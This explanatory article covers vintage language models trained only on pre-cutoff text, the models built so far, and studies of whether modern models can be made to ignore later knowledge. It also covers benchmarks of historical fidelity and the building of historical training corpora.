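# Vintage language models as a research tool for AI evaluation

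## What a vintage language model is

A vintage language model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date, as far as its makers can ensure. If the cutoff is the end of 1930, the text can include newspapers, patents and case law from the 1920s, but should include nothing about the Second World War. Researchers train these models from scratch on old print to ask them questions that would not be a fair test of a modern model, because its training text already contains the answers. Some researchers prefer the names "History LM" or "historical language model".

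*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) gives a small example of the effect. Liu trained a model of Classical Chinese on books written before 1840 and prompted it with "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses a mid-nineteenth-century word for the train. The model continued, "so named because it has the force of fire", a guess from the characters in the word. An earlier version, trained on books that Liu had dated by a rough rule, continued, "what is now called a train", which suggests that its training set included later text. Liu picked this prompt out of fourteen as an illustration, so the result does not measure the effect.

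### How a language model works

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The idea is more than a century old. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a set of teaching materials, traces it to the mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1913 analysed the sequence of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, and to Claude Shannon, who around 1950 used short sequences to measure how predictable written English is. Shannon could also generate imitation English this way, and it grew more realistic as he took more of the preceding text into account. Today's models do the same thing with far more context and with statistics that they learn during training. For a text cut into units $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model computes

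$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A language model estimates how probable each possible next unit of text is, given everything so far. It writes by picking a probable unit, adding it to the text and repeating.

The units are tokens, usually short words or pieces of words. Developers derive the list of tokens from a body of text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a list of 32,000 tokens from their own historical texts for their model TypewriterLM, because an off-the-shelf list would have included modern vocabulary. Liu's model uses 27,850 single Chinese characters as tokens. Token counts for different models are therefore only roughly comparable.

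A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its probabilities. They are random before training. In pretraining, the long first stage, an algorithm goes through the text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Prediction is usually measured by surprisal, $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave the actual text, so lower surprisal means better prediction. Liu's model averages 3.21 bits per character on text held back from training, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely characters.

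Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in a printed quiz. Post-training is the later, shorter training that teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The knowledge cutoff is the latest date that the training text is meant to come from.

A vintage model's cutoff sets the latest date for its training text, but much of that text can be older. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) makes this point about talkie-1930, whose name could suggest that all its text comes from 1930. TypewriterLM's texts date from 1700 to 1913, mostly from the nineteenth century, so the result is a blend of two centuries of print, unlike any person alive in 1913.

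Part of the interest in vintage language models comes from benchmark contamination, which occurs when a modern model's training text contains a test's questions or answers. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score overstates what it can work out.

Lookahead bias is the error of testing a model's forecasting on events whose outcomes were in its training text. A modern model that "predicts" the crash of 1929 may only be repeating text from a history book.

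A strict cutoff keeps both test questions and later events out of the training data, because text from 1930 cannot contain a programming test from 2021 or the result of the 1936 election. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but this is true only to the extent that the cutoff holds. Some later information leaked into the paper's own model, talkie-1930, which can name the American president of 1936.

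### Evans's proposal

Levine and colleagues credit the phrase "vintage" language model to the AI researcher Owain Evans. In his short talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans defined one as a large language model trained on text, and possibly images, up to a particular date. The date could be 2019, which he called the easier case, or 1900, or even AD 200.

Evans thought zero leakage was impossible and asked only for leakage low enough that the experiments stay interesting. He said that "there's a shadow of the future on past data" because what people store depends on what they care about. For example, a collection of surviving books from 1850 will over-represent the authors whom later readers valued, even if every page is genuine, and filtering by date can't correct for that.

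Evans would let a Roman-era model train on an accurate modern picture of a bee or of an egg cracking. There are no photographs from Roman times, but Romans could see such things for themselves. He wants to exclude information that people of the period could not have had. The date of a record is a convenient proxy for whether they could have had the information in it, but the proxy is sometimes wrong, which is what makes some of the cases below hard.

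Evans's first reason for building such models was forecasting. Developers add search tools, step-by-step reasoning and extra training to language models in the hope of making them good forecasters, and they need to know which additions work. Backtesting, which means testing a method on past events, is faster than waiting for new events, but it requires a model that does not know how the past events turned out. Evans imagined a model with a 2019 cutoff forecasting the next five years. He was more interested in whether it could predict the next six months once evidence of a pandemic began to accumulate, when human forecasters often went wrong, than in whether it would foresee the pandemic itself.

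The second use was invention. A model with a 1989 cutoff could try to come up with the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics, and one with a 1600 cutoff could try Newton's laws or probability theory. Evans cautioned that the older ideas may be simpler but still very hard to reach from what people knew at the time.

Both uses rest on an argument about training as well as testing. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, which does not guarantee that its answers will be true or its scientific ideas good. For that, developers need examples of good answers. Evans listed human judges, algorithms and history as sources. Human judges may struggle to rate a new scientific proposal, and algorithms can determine who won a game with known rules but cannot answer most questions about the world. History can supply a great many questions whose answers are now known, provided that the model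 being trained has not already learned them.

He also had humanistic reasons. One was conversation with the past, although he warned that people who left diaries and recorded speech would be badly over-represented. Another was to measure the originality of special relativity, or a Shakespeare play, by how low a probability it gets from a model trained on text up to just before it appeared. He also proposed training a model on both Western and Chinese texts, a combination no scholar had in 1200, and comparing it with a model trained on Western texts alone.

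Levine and colleagues add another reason. Today's models are all trained on text from the web or on text generated by other web-trained models. Much of what researchers believe about language models in general may therefore be true only of models that derive from the web. A capable model trained on something else would help researchers find out which of those beliefs hold more widely.

Evans acknowledged that the supply of text and the cost of training were obstacles. He said a modern model might need 50 trillion words, and a training run might cost upwards of $200 million. To get more from scarce text, he suggested having a model paraphrase it. That model would also have to be free of later knowledge, so he proposed training a weak 1900 model on clean text and using it to write extra material for a stronger one. To save money, he suggested training a model on text in date order, then making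 copies so that one could stop at 2021 while another continued to 2024.

### The models built so far

Several groups had built time-limited models before the current wave. Liu names Hosseini and colleagues, who in 2021 released models of nineteenth-century English divided into time slices. StoriesLM, which Suproteem Sarkar introduced in 2024, is a family trained on historical American newspapers. According to Luo and colleagues, its models have 110 million parameters each and cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. These are encoders, which fill in missing words and do not write continuous text. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues) applied the same principle to recent years, with models not exposed to later facts or later changes in the language. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes these as twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on news and on reconstructed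 old versions of Wikipedia. Such families are now common in finance, and are called point-in-time models. Evans's definition covers them, since it allows a cutoff as late as 2019.

Unlike these, the historical models of 2025 and 2026 generate text and have cutoffs before living memory, or nearly so. Some are one-person projects. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes TimeCapsuleLLM, by the student Hayk Grigorian, as a hobby project whose output is not always coherent. Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on Victorian books from the British Library. Willison (2026) relays a count of 28,035 books in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run*. Michael Hla released GPT-1900 in more than one size, and the model card *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)* covers a smaller version than the one Luo and colleagues tested. A team of economic historians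 trained versions of Ranke-4B with the same design but different cutoffs.

In the table, M stands for million and B for billion.

| Model | Text runs | Parameters | Training text | Language | Makers | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800 to 1875 | up to 1.22B | 90 GB of text | English (London) | Grigorian, later with Yaghoobian | Popular Science; Luo and colleagues |
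| Ranke-4B | to cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4B | 80B tokens | English | Göttlich, Loibner, Jiang and Voth | Luo and colleagues; Liu |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837 to 1899 | 0.34B | 2.93B tokens | English | Venturella | Willison; Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-1900 | to before 1900 | 1.68B and 3.29B | 22B tokens (smaller version) | English | Hla | *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)*; Luo and colleagues |
| talkie-1930 | to the end of 1930 | 13B | 260B tokens | English | Levine, Duvenaud and Radford | Levine and colleagues |
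| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.24B | 54B tokens | English | Luo, Shinnick and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
| Lüshi-1840 | to before 1840 | 983M | 1.24B tokens | Classical Chinese | Liu | Liu |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1800 to 1918 | 47M, 107M and 349M | 6.7B tokens | Polish | Kocur | Kocur |

The size of these models depends largely on how much old text is available. Kocur cites a rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that a given amount of computing is best used at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. On that rule, the million-word annotated corpus of nineteenth-century Polish would support only a tiny model of about a hundred thousand parameters. Dividing tokens by parameters gives 20 for both talkie-1930 and Ranke-4B, and Kocur gives 19.2 for the largest Wieszcz-XIX model. TypewriterLM has only about 7.5 tokens of distinct text per parameter, and its makers trained on the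 corpus 2.59 times to compensate. Lüshi-1840 has little more than one token per parameter, and Liu trained on its corpus nearly five times.

Money has mattered less than Evans expected, at least at this scale. Kocur trained all three Polish models for about $104, and Liu's model took 21 hours on a single graphics processor. The field is still far from the 50 trillion words Evans described. Even talkie-1930, which its makers believed in April 2026 to be the largest vintage model, was trained on about a two-hundredth of that amount.

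Levine and colleagues said in that announcement that they were already training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it in the summer. The model seems not to have come out on schedule. In late June the project's account on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, listed only the base model, a conversational version, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture and training compute but trained on web text. In mid-September the announcement still listed the larger model as planned for "this summer". The team also tentatively estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT.

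### Hard cases

A vintage model's parameters must start from random values or from another model that meets the cutoff, as those of Evans's forked models do. All the text that shapes the parameters after that must also meet the cutoff.

MonadGPT, which Langlais released in 2023, fails the starting-point requirement because Langlais fine-tuned a modern model on old text. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller collection. However old that collection is, fine-tuning does not remove what the model's parameters already carry from pretraining on modern text. Liu therefore says that MonadGPT has no cutoff, and cites work by Underwood and colleagues, who argue that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* counts MonadGPT among the important early steps, but calls for an explicitly enforced cutoff in any model meant for historical work.

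SikuGPT fails for the same reason, since its makers started from saved versions of GPT-2, a modern model. It looks like a stronger candidate because they continued pretraining on the *Siku quanshu*, an imperial Chinese library completed in 1782, instead of teaching a style of conversation. But adding old text does not undo GPT-2's training on modern text.

Training from scratch is not enough either. Liu describes another small Chinese model, trained from scratch on a large collection of classical texts that includes a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. A model of "Classical Chinese" made this way has a language and a literary tradition but no cutoff. Liu thinks this happens by default unless somebody deliberately builds a cutoff and then measures it.

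Evans considered "compartmentalized" models, which are trained on text from all periods, with a date on every document. A user would ask for text from 1900, and the model would continue in the manner of documents labelled 1900. This approach provides plenty of training text, but the same parameters have to fit the documents of 1900 and those of 2024, and the date labels don't prevent later documents from influencing the 1900 text. If the model then "foresees" the First World War, nobody can say whether the foresight came from the older documents. Evans said that this is not a true vintage model, but suggested using one to assist a true vintage model on jobs where some contamination would do little harm.

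Of these cases, only old texts in modern editions get a qualified yes. Liu admits a book if its author wrote it before 1840, even if it was first printed later. Twentieth-century editors supplied all of the punctuation and paragraphing, and software converted many of the characters from modern simplified forms, so Liu claims the cutoff only for the wording, not for spelling or punctuation. Kocur made a similar compromise, taking clean literary texts with modernised spelling from the digital library Wolne Lektury and relying on scanned periodicals for the spelling of the time. Modernised texts would ruin a study of nineteenth-century spelling, but they seem acceptable by Evans's standard, because a modern comma in an old sentence reveals about as little of the future as his picture of a bee.

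Editors' notes and later translations can fall after the cutoff even when the original work does not. Kocur's corpus was supposed to stop at 1918, but after training Kocur found that it included eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The library had classified them by literary period. Together with 79 translations still in copyright, they make up only 0.04% of the corpus, but a model trained on such texts meets the definition only approximately. Liu carefully describes the Lüshi-1840 corpus as "selected and cleaned for" an 1840 cutoff, with known exceptions.

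Post-training can also make a model less vintage. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie-1930 to converse using examples from etiquette manuals and other period reference books. They then used one modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers and another, Claude Opus 4.6, to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways. The released conversational version, which most visitors to the website use, is therefore a vintage model with some modern training, and the released base model fits the term better.

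## Can a modern model be told to ignore what came later?

A model trained from scratch on old print lacks most of what makes modern models capable. A cheaper alternative is to tell a strong modern model to assume an earlier date, or to fine-tune it on old prose until it writes in the style of the period. Neither method works for testing forecasts, but the newest models have become fairly good at imitating how people of a period wrote.

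### Why a correct answer proves so little

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, treat this as a problem of identification, the econometric term for whether the available data can pin down a quantity at all. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model would have forecast at time $t$. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the model as it exists, trained on everything, and let $\theta_t$ be the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from the information available at $t$. The researcher wants

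$$Y_t^{\star}=\arg\max_{y}\,S_{\theta_t}(y;Q_t),$$

where $Q_t$ is the question and $S$ is the score that the model gives to each possible answer $y$. But the researcher can only observe

$$Y(P)=\arg\max_{y}\,S_{\theta}(y;Q_t,P),$$

where $P$ is an added instruction such as "use only data before 2010". The instruction changes the prompt and leaves $\theta$ as it was.

If a model told to ignore later events answers correctly, it may have made a good forecast, or the instruction may have failed and the model may have recalled the outcome. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because it could be a real forecast or an imitation of the forecasts that people made at the time, which the model has also read. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any observed answer is compatible with every possible value of $Y_t^{\star}$. The same holds for a model fine-tuned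 to "forget" later events, because an outside observer can't tell whether it has forgotten them or learned to withhold them.

The qualifier "without further assumptions" matters because skill is not a believable explanation when a model gets hundreds of exact figures right, even if the theorem allows it. So it also matters how much these models remember in practice.

### Recall, date instructions and masking

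Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023. They asked it for the values of statistics on given dates. Its answers for monthly US unemployment were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points from 1990 to September 2023, and by 0.26 points for the 17 months after its cutoff. They also showed it each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* with the dates removed. It named the right month and year for 90% of days before the cutoff and 21% of days after it.

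They then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it to predict GDP growth for each quarter. In one version, the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and the predictions fell on the correct side of 2.5% growth for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of quarters after it. Beyond the model's real cutoff, the figure was 40%, based on only six quarters.

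The placement of the instruction made a large difference. When the researchers repeated it in the user's message, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its accuracy on the other 13 was 69%. The refusals don't show whether GPT-4o ignored the later figures or knew them and withheld them. Stock prices provide clearer evidence. When instructed to use nothing from after 2015, GPT-4o gave daily closing levels of the S&P 500 share index for 2016 to 2023 with an average error of 0.03%, which is more accurate than anyone can forecast the stock market.

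Another proposed remedy is masking, in which a researcher strips names, dates and numbers from a document so that nothing in it should point to a remembered outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of earnings calls, in which chief executives discuss quarterly results. One masked statement mentioned rising sales, production bottlenecks, a large order and a helpful change in tax law. GPT-4o identified it as coming from the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. The model named the right company for every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, for 66% of calls by large companies overall, and for 31% of calls by small ones.

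Their evidence on short texts is weaker. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. They compare this with 1.4% for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Masking may therefore hide a company's identity in a short, generic headline. That doesn't make the headline safe to use, since the model could still recognise the general state of the economy.

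### Fake date tests

Recalling a figure is not quite the same as forecasting one. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) tests forecasts directly. It supplies the kind of extra assumption that the identification argument requires, namely that a model that ignores later events should give the same forecast from the same figures, whatever year the prompt gives. Fake date test I works as follows.

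1. Choose a past date, such as 15 May 2005, and collect the figures published by then. The Federal Reserve's interest rate was 3.0%, GDP growth was 3.6% and inflation was 3.5%.
2. Give the model these figures, tell it that today is 15 May 2005, and forbid any knowledge from after 15 May 2002. Ask for the interest rate a year ahead, and repeat this 100 times.
3. Repeat with the same figures and the same ban, but tell the model that today is 15 February 2030.
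4. Compare the two sets of 100 forecasts with a statistical test of whether they come from the same distribution.

The ban ends three years before the forecast date so that the three figures are the model's only legitimate knowledge of conditions in 2005. If the forecasts for 2005 and 2030 differ, it is probably because the real date led the model to recall what happened next.

In Fake date test II, the ban starts on the forecast date itself. The model may now use what it has read about early 2005, such as speeches by central bankers, but it has nothing comparable for 2030. Because of this difference, which leads to what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, a backtest can overstate how well a model will forecast the real future even if no outcome leaks.

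They ran both tests on three open-weight models from 2025, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. The models forecast interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. All three models failed both tests. Because they failed test I, their test II results can't be used to separate context bias from plain lookahead bias.

One of their sample answers shows why reading a model's explanation doesn't reveal whether it remembered the outcome. For the 2005 prompt above, Kimi-K2 cited the Federal Reserve's rate rises of 1994 and 1999, reasoned that the economy was growing above trend, and forecast a rate of 5.0% for May 2006. The Federal Reserve raised its rate to 5% that month. The reasoning is sensible and uses only old precedents, but the answer could still have come from memory.

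A model might also fail because it reacts to dates for reasons unrelated to knowledge of later events. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the ban close to the models' release, so that the models had little to ignore, and varying the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed a little, but mostly by less than they had between real and fake dates. A model may also have misread the prompt and taken "today" as the cutoff. Passing would prove little, since a model could leak the same information into both sets of forecasts. The three models also answer without a separate reasoning stage, so we can't infer from these results how today's reasoning models would do.

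### When the memory is inaccurate

A model's memory can spoil a test even when it is inaccurate. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an April 2024 cutoff, recalled economic data. For the decades since 1990, its typical error was about 0.1 percentage points for unemployment but more than one point for GDP growth.

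The model's errors in GDP came partly from mixing first estimates with later revisions. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and then revise it, sometimes for years, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first estimate for the latest quarter. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figures for 1980 to 2019, the blend of the two published series that best fit the model's answers was 59% revised figures and 41% first estimates. When they asked for the first estimates, the revised figures still made up 34% of the blend. A model asked to forecast as if it were 1995 would therefore start from numbers that partly reflect later revisions.

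They also tested whether the model drew on information from the following quarter when told to use no data from after quarter $t$. They compared its error for quarter $t$ with the next quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. If the model followed the instruction, the two should be unrelated. A simple comparison showed no relationship, but one appeared after they controlled for current, past and expected growth. It appeared both for 1960 to 1989 and for 1990 to 2024 without the pandemic year, but not for the full period. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

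A test of release dates gave a clearer result. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked the model which month's data was the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the model's answers for at least one indicator cited data that had not yet been released. Telling the model to be less cautious led to fewer answers citing outdated data but more citing unreleased data.

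Even with leakage on this scale, the model's forecasts for past dates were about as accurate as the professionals', and often somewhat better, which is not good enough to look suspicious. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model's poor recall partly offsets the advantage of leaked information. A contaminated backtest can therefore produce a believable score.

### Anachronism in style and outlook

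A modern model's phrasing and attitudes are also modern, which is a different problem for historians who want it to represent an earlier period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Because people are poor at dating prose, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate publication dates. They then measured how far the distribution of estimated dates for the continuations diverged from that for real passages, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

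The divergence was 0.310 with one example passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so extra examples did not help. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages reduced the divergence to 0.002. GPT-1914, a small vintage model that the same researchers trained on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

By this measure fine-tuning looks like a complete substitute for a vintage model, but human readers were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects people now understand differently. One passage was about beriberi, which doctors at the time often blamed on a fungus. Another described sunrise on the moon in rich colours, since nobody in 1913 had seen a photograph taken on a world without air. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on such passages, then showed expert readers four unlabelled answers to a question and asked which one came from a period source.

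The readers picked the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the fine-tuned model's answer had been a perfect imitation, they would have picked it as often as the real passage. Up to a fifth of the prompted answers, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer of 1914 would have written.

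Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period prose. Their evidence only partly supports this. They left GPT-1914 out of the human tests, and its text was less coherent than GPT-4o's, so the study does not show that a vintage model would have fooled the readers. Fine-tuning was also cheaper, at $29.50 for the version in the human tests, while training GPT-1914 cost about $1,440.

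### The Chronologic benchmark

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are much better at this task. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions for *Chronologic*, based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a short description of its source, because people within the period disagreed. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the standpoint of a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu. Basu answered that a Hindu college had existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 government report that gives Macaulay the credit.

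The questions fall into three groups:

- **Infill** (359 questions): supply a missing phrase, sentence or topic sentence.
- **Generation** (273 questions): write a short passage to suit a particular source, or a line of dialogue for a fictional character.
- **Knowledge and inference** (234 questions): give a fact, solve a textbook problem, or recognise that nobody at the time could have answered. A question about the ferrite rod antenna, set in 1924, should get the reply "insufficient information", since the antenna did not exist until the 1940s.

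The researchers avoided famous books, which modern models may have memorised. As a check, they asked four modern models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the source books, and the models got none right in 240 attempts.

Chronologic has two scoring methods, and they produce nearly opposite rankings. One of them, likelihood scoring, compares the probability a model gives the real period answer with those it gives wrong or anachronistic answers, so it needs a model whose probabilities can be inspected. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model gave a real answer the highest probability.

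| Model | Infill | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie-1930's modern twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

The talkie-1930 base model leads in every column. On infill, it does about twice as well as its modern twin, which is the fairest comparison. Much of this advantage comes from style, because the answers are long enough for their wording to dominate the score, and a modern model assigns higher probability to modern wording. As expected, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on 119 old books closed most of the gap on infill. It closed much less of the gap on generation and slightly lowered the model's knowledge score.

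In free generation, each model writes its own answer. For 520 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with a real one, both unlabeled, and passes the model's answer if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions are matters of degree, so Claude Sonnet 5 compares each answer with several real and wrong ones. A statistical model then converts the wins and losses into a score on a scale where real period answers average 90. A separate classifier measures date fidelity, or how closely the style matches the target date.

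| Model | Infill | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on old books | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
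| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Here the recent reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, easily score highest. On generation, talkie-1930 beats Qwen 2.5 72B. It also scores higher than GPT-4o, but by less than the 11 points that Underwood and colleagues treat as significant. Weak instruction-following probably explains much of talkie-1930's low infill score, given how well the base model recognised real answers to the same questions.

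More surprisingly, the conversational version of talkie-1930 sounds about 13 years too late on average, while GPT-6 Astra is off by about four years. A cutoff keeps later text out of a model's training data but doesn't help it distinguish the writing of 1850 from that of 1920, and talkie-1930's corpus probably contains more text from the later decades.

On generation, even the best models score well below the 90 that real answers get. Asked to write as an American military engineer in 1861, GPT-4o wrote that the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns would serve alongside rifled ones "until rifled technology matures further", which shows too much confidence that rifled guns would win out. Newer models tend to exaggerate the period, misplacing "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious. The scores also depend on Claude models as judges, so no Claude models were tested. Six human readers agreed with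 the partial-credit rankings on 69% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other.

A model with a high score may still be using its later knowledge. For example, knowing when ferrite rods appeared helps it recognize that a question about them has no answer in 1924.

### Where a modern model is enough

Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if they knew what happened later. If it wouldn't, a modern model is usually safe to use for tasks such as extracting names and reported figures from an old document. Listing the "risks" mentioned in a 2007 earnings call looks like extraction too, but it is not safe, because the 2008 financial crisis changed what readers regard as a risk. Judging by the Chronologic results, a recent reasoning model is probably also good enough to play a Victorian journalist for a class, as long as the students know they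 are reading pastiche.

Measuring the period's own writing is harder. Underwood and colleagues imagine extracting pieces of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how probable each one is in different years, countries and genres, to trace how manners changed. This needs a model whose probabilities match those of the period's writing, and one plausible answer from a chatbot doesn't show that they match. They think no model is good enough yet, but talkie-1930 came closest.

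A modern model is unsuitable for backtesting, or for testing whether a model could have reached a later discovery, however well it imitates the period. Researchers can restrict themselves to events after its cutoff, but there are often too few of these to reliably separate skill from memory. They can instead use a vintage or point-in-time model, whose makers in effect build $\theta_t$ directly, to the extent that its training data excludes later text. But the models built this way so far are much smaller than GPT-4o, so their forecasts don't show what a model of GPT-4o's size would have predicted from the same text.

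## Turning old print into training text

Vintage models are much smaller than GPT-4o largely because their makers run short of usable text. All of that text began on paper, so somebody has to scan the pages, convert the images into characters and clean up the result before a model can train on it. Each step loses or damages some of the text.

### Where the text comes from

Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM both draw on the books of Harvard Library, which began digitising them with Google in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 volumes that they identified as out of copyright. These volumes hold about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages, including about 106 billion in English. About 60% of the scanned collection has a catalogue date between 1820 and 1920. Another 32% has no usable date, partly because the catalogue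 often gives a periodical the date range of its whole series.

Undated text is a problem for anyone who wants a training cutoff date. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project to build a small pre-1900 model. Constantin discarded every document without a year, and could be certain of the year for only 5,300 books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of transcribed books.

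Luo and colleagues took nearly all of TypewriterCorpus, the training text of TypewriterLM, from the Harvard collection.

| Source | Kind of text | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | Library books | 52,736 | 97.68% |
| British Library books | Library books | 915 | 1.69% |
| Hansard | Parliamentary debates | 193 | 0.36% |
| Royal Society Corpus | Scientific papers | 70 | 0.13% |
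| Old Bailey Corpus | London criminal trials | 39 | 0.07% |
| Corpus of Late Modern English Texts | Mostly literary | 31 | 0.06% |
| Four smaller collections | Dialogues, tracts, prose, pamphlets | 1.2 | under 0.01% |

They added the smaller collections for variety, but the corpus still has more than 1,300 tokens from Harvard's books for every token from a trial. They did not test whether other proportions would work better.

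Levine and colleagues gathered a wider range of material for talkie-1930, including newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law as well as books. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to that date. The Harvard collection has only about 106 billion tokens of English, so more than half of talkie's 260 billion probably came from elsewhere. Outsiders can't check the mix, because the team did not release the training text with the model. Willison (2026) hoped they would release the text, since it is all out of copyright.

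Kocur collected 3.1 billion words of Polish text for Wieszcz-XIX. Newspapers and magazines make up 81% of the scanned text, and literary works transcribed without OCR errors add less than 1%.

### Whose writing is missing

TypewriterCorpus comes almost entirely from American and British institutions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not represent other English-speaking regions or other languages. Its mix of subjects also reflects what a university library collects. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that law accounts for 13% of Harvard's scanned volumes and philosophy, psychology and religion for another 12%, while technology accounts for less than 2%.

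Some knowledge was never written down. Evans pointed out that engineers in 1800 knew a great deal that they probably didn't put into manuals, and suggested recovering part of it from pictures of old machines and tools. He was less worried about the lack of casual conversation, the old equivalent of social media, because he doubted it mattered much for forecasting or invention. It matters more for studying how ordinary people thought. People who could not write, or could not get published, appear in old books mainly through other people's descriptions. The Old Bailey Corpus, which records speech from criminal trials, is a partial exception, though people speak differently in court than in everyday life.

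The Polish corpus is lopsided in another way, with most of its scanned documents coming from one of the three states that ruled parts of Poland in the nineteenth century. Austria-Hungary accounts for 62% of the documents, the Russian Empire for 23% and Germany for 6%. Kocur got 79% of the text from the Jagiellonian Digital Library. The press holdings of the Polish National Library are absent because its server blocked access during collection.

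This affects even spelling. Polish printers of the time wrote the word for "commission" as either *komisya* or *komisja*. In Kocur's corpus, the newer *-cja* type of ending makes up 52% of cases in print from the Russian Empire, 24% in print from Austria-Hungary and 7% in print from Germany. The spelling a model learns as normal for 1900 therefore depends on which region's newspapers a library scanned.

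### From scans to sentences

OCR software reads a page line by line and keeps everything on it, including page numbers and library stamps. Each team that used the Harvard text had to remove this clutter for itself. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, therefore published a cleaned version of the whole collection. The main steps were these:

1. Remove pages scanned twice. There were about two million, including 560 of the 692 page images of one book, *Memoir of Isaac Richardson*.
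2. Repair words split at the end of a line. A small statistical model compares three options: joining the halves ("information"), keeping the hyphen ("mother-in-law"), or keeping it as a dash followed by a space. It joined the halves in about 89% of cases.
3. Remove running headers, the short lines that repeat a title at the top of each page. The program deletes a line near the top or bottom of a page if it recurs at least three times within five pages. It deleted 273 million header and footer lines.
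4. Remove page numbers by deleting short numeric lines near the top or bottom of a page. This took out 434 million lines.

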